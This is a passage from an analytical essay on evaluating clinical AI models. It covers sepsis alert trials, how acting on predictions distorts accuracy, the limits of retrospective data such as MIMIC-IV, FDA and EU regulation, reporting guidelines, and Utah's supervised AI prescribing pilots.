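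Detecting a sepsis alert's effect on mortality can require a very large trial. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If that association is causal, an alert speeds up treatment by one hour, and 10% of sepsis patients would otherwise die, the death rate would fall to about 9.6%. A trial would need about 87,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual significance level. The four health systems in the Epic study had 7,401 in total. If the TREWS difference of 3.3 percentage points were entirely causal, about 1,900 in each group would be enough. But by the same 4% rule, treatment would have to start roughly five hours earlier to reduce mortality that much.

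### When a model changes the outcome it predicts

Once staff act on a model's output, its measured accuracy no longer shows whether the model is any good. For example, a model might flag 200 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of death. In a silent trial, 40% of the flagged patients die and 5% of the others do. The hospital then shows the alerts to staff. If staff give the flagged patients extra treatment that halves their death rate to 20%, the model will look less accurate. If staff instead take the alert as a sign that treatment is futile and cut it back, and the death rate rises to 60%, the model will look more accurate.

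| Of 1,000 patients | Alerts hidden | Alerts lead to effective treatment | Alerts lead staff to cut back treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Deaths among the other 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All deaths | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of deaths flagged | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The model scores worse on every measure of accuracy when its alerts save 40 lives, and better when they cause 40 deaths. The AUROC changes because the predictions now affect whether patients die, which is the outcome being predicted. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would therefore switch off the useful system and keep the harmful one.

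A prediction can even cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model gave the 200 flagged patients a 60% risk of death, when only 40% of them would have died with full treatment. If staff cut back treatment because of the prediction and 60% die, a calibration check will show no error, and nothing in the resulting records will show that the model overestimated the risk under full treatment.

Updating the model on these records can make care worse. Wingert and colleagues describe how this can happen with a model that works. If clinicians prevent deaths among high-risk patients, recalibration lowers those patients' predicted risk. They may then fall below the threshold and lose the care that was keeping them alive. In the harmful case, recalibration raises the predicted risk from 40% to 60%, which gives staff even more reason to hold back treatment.

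Hospitals can measure a model's effect on care by comparing deaths instead of predictions. If a hospital shows the model's alerts on a random half of its wards and hides them on the rest, the difference between 120 deaths and 80, or between 120 and 160, measures the effect directly. The wards with hidden alerts also give an undistorted measure of accuracy. If the alerts proved to save lives, continuing to hide them after the trial would be hard to justify, so hospitals that keep using a model gradually lose the means to check it. Records from before the model's introduction can't have been affected by it, so for measuring accuracy alone, an old dataset such as MIMIC-IV has an advantage over recent records from a hospital already using the model.

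## The case for relying on retrospective data, and what regulators accept

Testing clinical AI on stored records is convenient, but more importantly, a model's errors harm no patients, and outsiders can check the results if the dataset is public. Regulators also accept tests on past patients for most AI devices.

### The defenders' case

MIMIC's makers base their case mainly on its openness. Johnson and colleagues call broad reuse of medical data "desirable for the greatest public good" and cite studies in which patients almost uniformly agreed that de-identified data should be used to improve medical practice. That agreement partly answers Barlas's objection about consent, although general approval is not the same as permission to use one's own records. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, which introduced the previous version, argues that open data allow studies to be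 "reproduced and improved in ways that would not otherwise be possible".

Shared data make MIMIC studies easier to scrutinize. Gottesman and colleagues could test the methods behind the AI Clinician because they had the same records, and Ramadan and colleagues could check published inputs against public documentation. Errors in private hospital data are much harder for outsiders to find.

Heart-rhythm research also provides a precedent. In the 1970s Roger Mark, whose laboratory at MIT later built MIMIC, began collecting heart recordings to test programs that detect abnormal rhythms. Most researchers then kept their data private. According to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, Mark's team shared theirs because they expected that more analysts would produce a better understanding of arrhythmias, and the database became part of a federal requirement for evaluating commercial algorithms.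 *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (Clifford, 2026) recounts that the database held only 48 half-hour recordings, but experts had labelled all of its roughly 109,000 heartbeats. The precedent is strongest for similar tasks, where an expert can see the correct answer in the data, as with an abnormal heartbeat. No expert can determine the effect of an untried sepsis treatment from a patient's record.

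Static data also contain many cases of rare events. A complication that affects one hospitalisation in 1,000 would appear about 546 times in MIMIC-IV. A hospital that started collecting cases today, at the rate the dataset grew, would need 15 years to collect as many.

Developers replace models faster than researchers can run trials. To detect a fall in sepsis deaths as large as the one in the TREWS study, a trial would need about 3,800 patients, or nearly four years at a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year. With retrospective data, a team can test each new version of a model on the same stored patient records within days. This needs no connection to a hospital's systems, whereas a live study requires a team to integrate the model, obtain approvals and maintain it throughout (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*). A trial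 can partly keep up with new versions by testing a service whose model the developer updates along the way, but the result then applies to no single version.

### From a good score to better care

The usual inference from a retrospective test has five premises:

1. The model scores well on past patients.
2. Future patients will resemble those past patients.
3. The model's inputs will be available when it has to make a prediction.
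4. The outcome it predicts is the right one.
5. Good predictions will lead staff to give better care.

If all five premises hold, using the model will improve care. If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 59%. At 80% each, the chance is 33%.

A good score may come from luck or from information recorded after the prediction. Defenders can reply that researchers can correct both faults by calculating in advance how precise a score will be and by tracing inputs to their sources. Organisers of public competitions can also hide the test patients' data. Clifford, who leads PhysioNet's annual competitions, describes limiting each team to 15 entries and running every team's code on data that the organisers never release.

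Future patients may differ from past ones because hospitals, treatments and recording habits differ. But the typical drop in AUROC at a new hospital is modest, and the hospital can test and recalibrate the model on its own past records before anyone uses it.

Inputs that look available in a finished record may arrive late or never in a live feed. Filtering by filing time removes much of this problem, and the Michigan infection model lost little accuracy on the live feed. But filtering would not have shown the UCLA team that it would have to drop nearly half of its model's inputs.

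Deng and colleagues warn that many teams choose an outcome because the database contains it, so the prediction may not lead to any treatment. A team can fix a doubtful definition by having physicians review charts, or by showing that its result holds under several definitions. To choose a more useful outcome, it has to ask clinicians what they would do differently with the prediction.

The last premise is the weakest, because staff may ignore an accurate alert or already know what it tells them. Defenders can reasonably reply that accuracy may be enough to infer a benefit when trials have shown that a treatment helps patients with a certain condition and a program finds those patients more reliably than doctors do. A program that finds blood clots on scans could qualify, unless it finds smaller clots than the trial patients had, since treating those may do more harm than good. For most tools,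 researchers have not collected the evidence. In Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, only 13 of 275 publications recorded any measure of workflow or process.

### Whether a bad score is enough to stop a model

A more modest claim is that a bad retrospective score is enough to reject a model, even though a good one proves little. This holds in most cases because leakage, hindsight and repeated tuning usually raise scores, so a model that does badly despite them is unlikely to do better on live patients. Rejecting it at this stage takes little effort and exposes nobody to harm.

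But some bad scores have other explanations. The test may be too small, or the label may be wrong, as when a sepsis rule counts a correct alert as false because staff missed the infection. The archive may also lack something the model needs, such as doctors' progress notes, which MIMIC-IV does not include.

Past treatment can also make correct predictions look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without prompt care. Doctors notice most of the 60 and prevent 45 of the deteriorations. The record contains only the other 15, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 15%, even though 60% of the patients it flagged needed prompt care. The model would have added little in that hospital, but it might be valuable in one with fewer doctors on duty at night.

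A model's failure at one hospital may also not predict how well a version rebuilt on that hospital's data would perform, as with the model that predicted children's need for intensive care. A bad score is therefore a strong reason not to deploy a model, but a weaker reason to abandon the method behind it.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo pathway, where the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which has the strictest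 requirements.

The 510(k) pathway does not require prospective testing in people, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. For AI devices generally, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). FDA also lets a company agree on future changes to a model in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan", so the company doesn't need a new submission for each update.

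Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is exempt from FDA review if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. FDA's 2022 guidance on the law, since revised, gave sepsis alarm software as an example of a device that is not exempt.

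In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess these products before sale. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the product goes on sale, but the regulation doesn't require a randomised trial of every product. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* argues that regulators have given too little guidance on suitable methods for this evaluation. The paper also describes Prof. Valmed, the first language model approved as a class IIb device. It received the EU's CE mark in 2025 and answers doctors' questions by searching a curated collection of guidelines and published research.

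The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI devices that need such an independent assessment as high-risk. It requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and suited to the place of use. A company that tested a model only on MIMIC-IV would struggle to show that its data met these requirements for a Polish hospital. The act also requires human oversight and records of the system's operation. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and easing how they apply to medical devices.

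### Reporting standards

Researchers have written three guidelines on what a good study should contain. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting how a team developed or tested a prediction model, including its data sources, outcome definition, sample size and handling of missing data. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether such a study is likely to be biased. One criterion is whether the inputs would be available when the model is used, which discharge codes would not be. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients, and lists details to report, such as how staff used it and what errors occurred.

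None of the three guidelines sets a minimum score, so a team can comply fully while reporting that its model performs poorly. A retrospective study can satisfy TRIPOD+AI, but DECIDE-AI applies only once a model reaches the clinic. Few teams cite these guidelines. Among 86 studies of intensive-care AI that combines several types of data, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* found two that acknowledged following the original TRIPOD and one that followed TRIPOD+AI. Other teams may have reported the same details without naming a guideline.

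### How many cleared devices had prospective evidence

In the newest count, Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They describe all 34 as prospective in the text, but their table lists 30 as prospective and four as retrospective. Only three devices (0.2% of the total) had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Leo Celi, a co-author of the study, also helped to create MIMIC-IV.

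The count is probably too low, because the team found trials through links in FDA's summaries and would have missed any that weren't linked. An earlier review of 903 devices, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, found that 8% of clinical investigations were prospective and another 2% randomised. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 505 of those devices had a clinical study. If the percentages refer to these 505, about 40 devices had a prospective study and about 10 a randomised one, more than Abulibdeh and colleagues found in a larger group. That is still only about one in 20 of the 903. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, so we can learn little about intensive care from either count.

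Ren and colleagues also examined recalls. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of these studies were not prospective, so the comparison mainly favours testing on patients' data, including retrospectively, over not testing at all. But the devices also differed in other ways, such as whether they combined software with hardware (12.1% recalled) or were software alone (2.1%). After adjustment for such differences, a typical device had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

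### A sepsis monitor cleared in 2026

On April 30, 2026, FDA cleared a sepsis monitor from Bayesian Health, a Johns Hopkins University spin-off. The company announced the decision on May 12 in a release carried by Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. According to the release, continuous sepsis monitors had historically been outside FDA's oversight, which is consistent with hundreds of hospitals having adopted Epic's model.

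The predicate for Bayesian Health's monitor was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which scores a patient once, after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. FDA's De Novo decision, *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, created the device class and limited it to use alongside other assessments. Bayesian Health's monitor uses 115 inputs and updates its prediction for every adult patient within an hour of new data, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. FDA accepted that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

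The clearance was based on 7,732 consecutive visits to four US hospitals, according to the FDA (2026) summary. A program first screened out visits with no sign of infection and related organ damage. Physicians then reviewed the remaining charts retrospectively and decided who had sepsis and when it began, which gives a better label than an automatic rule would. It is unclear from the summary whether the monitor ran live or on stored records.

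| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis visits flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
| Other visits never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

Before the study, the company set a target that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 80% for both of the first two measures. The monitor missed the target on sensitivity. To pass, it needed to catch about 198 of the 233 cases, about 13 more than it did. FDA cleared it anyway, citing its overall performance, including the share of its flags that were correct, which the agency judged against the low rate of sepsis (3%) in an unselected population. Clearance is defensible for a shortfall that small, but it weakens the purpose of setting a target in advance.

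A flag also counted as correct if it came as late as 24 hours after sepsis began, so the 79.4% doesn't show how often the monitor gave an early warning. The summary reports no lead times. It also doesn't report performance before staff first acted, although the inputs include medications and requests for specialist advice, which can reflect a doctor's suspicion.

In its release, the company says that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. It cites the 2022 TREWS study, which compared quick responses to alerts with slow ones and does not appear in FDA's summary. The agency did not require proof that the monitor reduces deaths. The company has a plan to track the product's accuracy after sale. FDA's database lists no predetermined change control plan for the monitor, so the company has no advance agreement that would let it update the model without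 considering whether it needs a new submission.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Another approach is to let a system treat patients under supervision and loosen the supervision as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

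The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and says that the state does not endorse the technology. The company may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical or medical harm, and it may share de-identified patient data with state-vetted outside auditors.

Such a pilot shows what happens when the system's own prescriptions reach real patients, which MIMIC-IV cannot show. The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare harms. If the first 100 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Staged review also has no comparison group, so it can show whether physicians accept the prescriptions but not whether patients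 do better than they would if a doctor prescribed. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may be more inclined to agree with it.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, drew stronger objections. It has a similar design, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot. The letter strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen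 objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous.

This approach suits acne creams because most mistakes are mild and a physician can correct them days later. An intensive-care model that sets norepinephrine doses could go through the first stage, with a doctor approving each dose. In the second stage, a review the next morning would come too late for a patient whose blood pressure had collapsed overnight.
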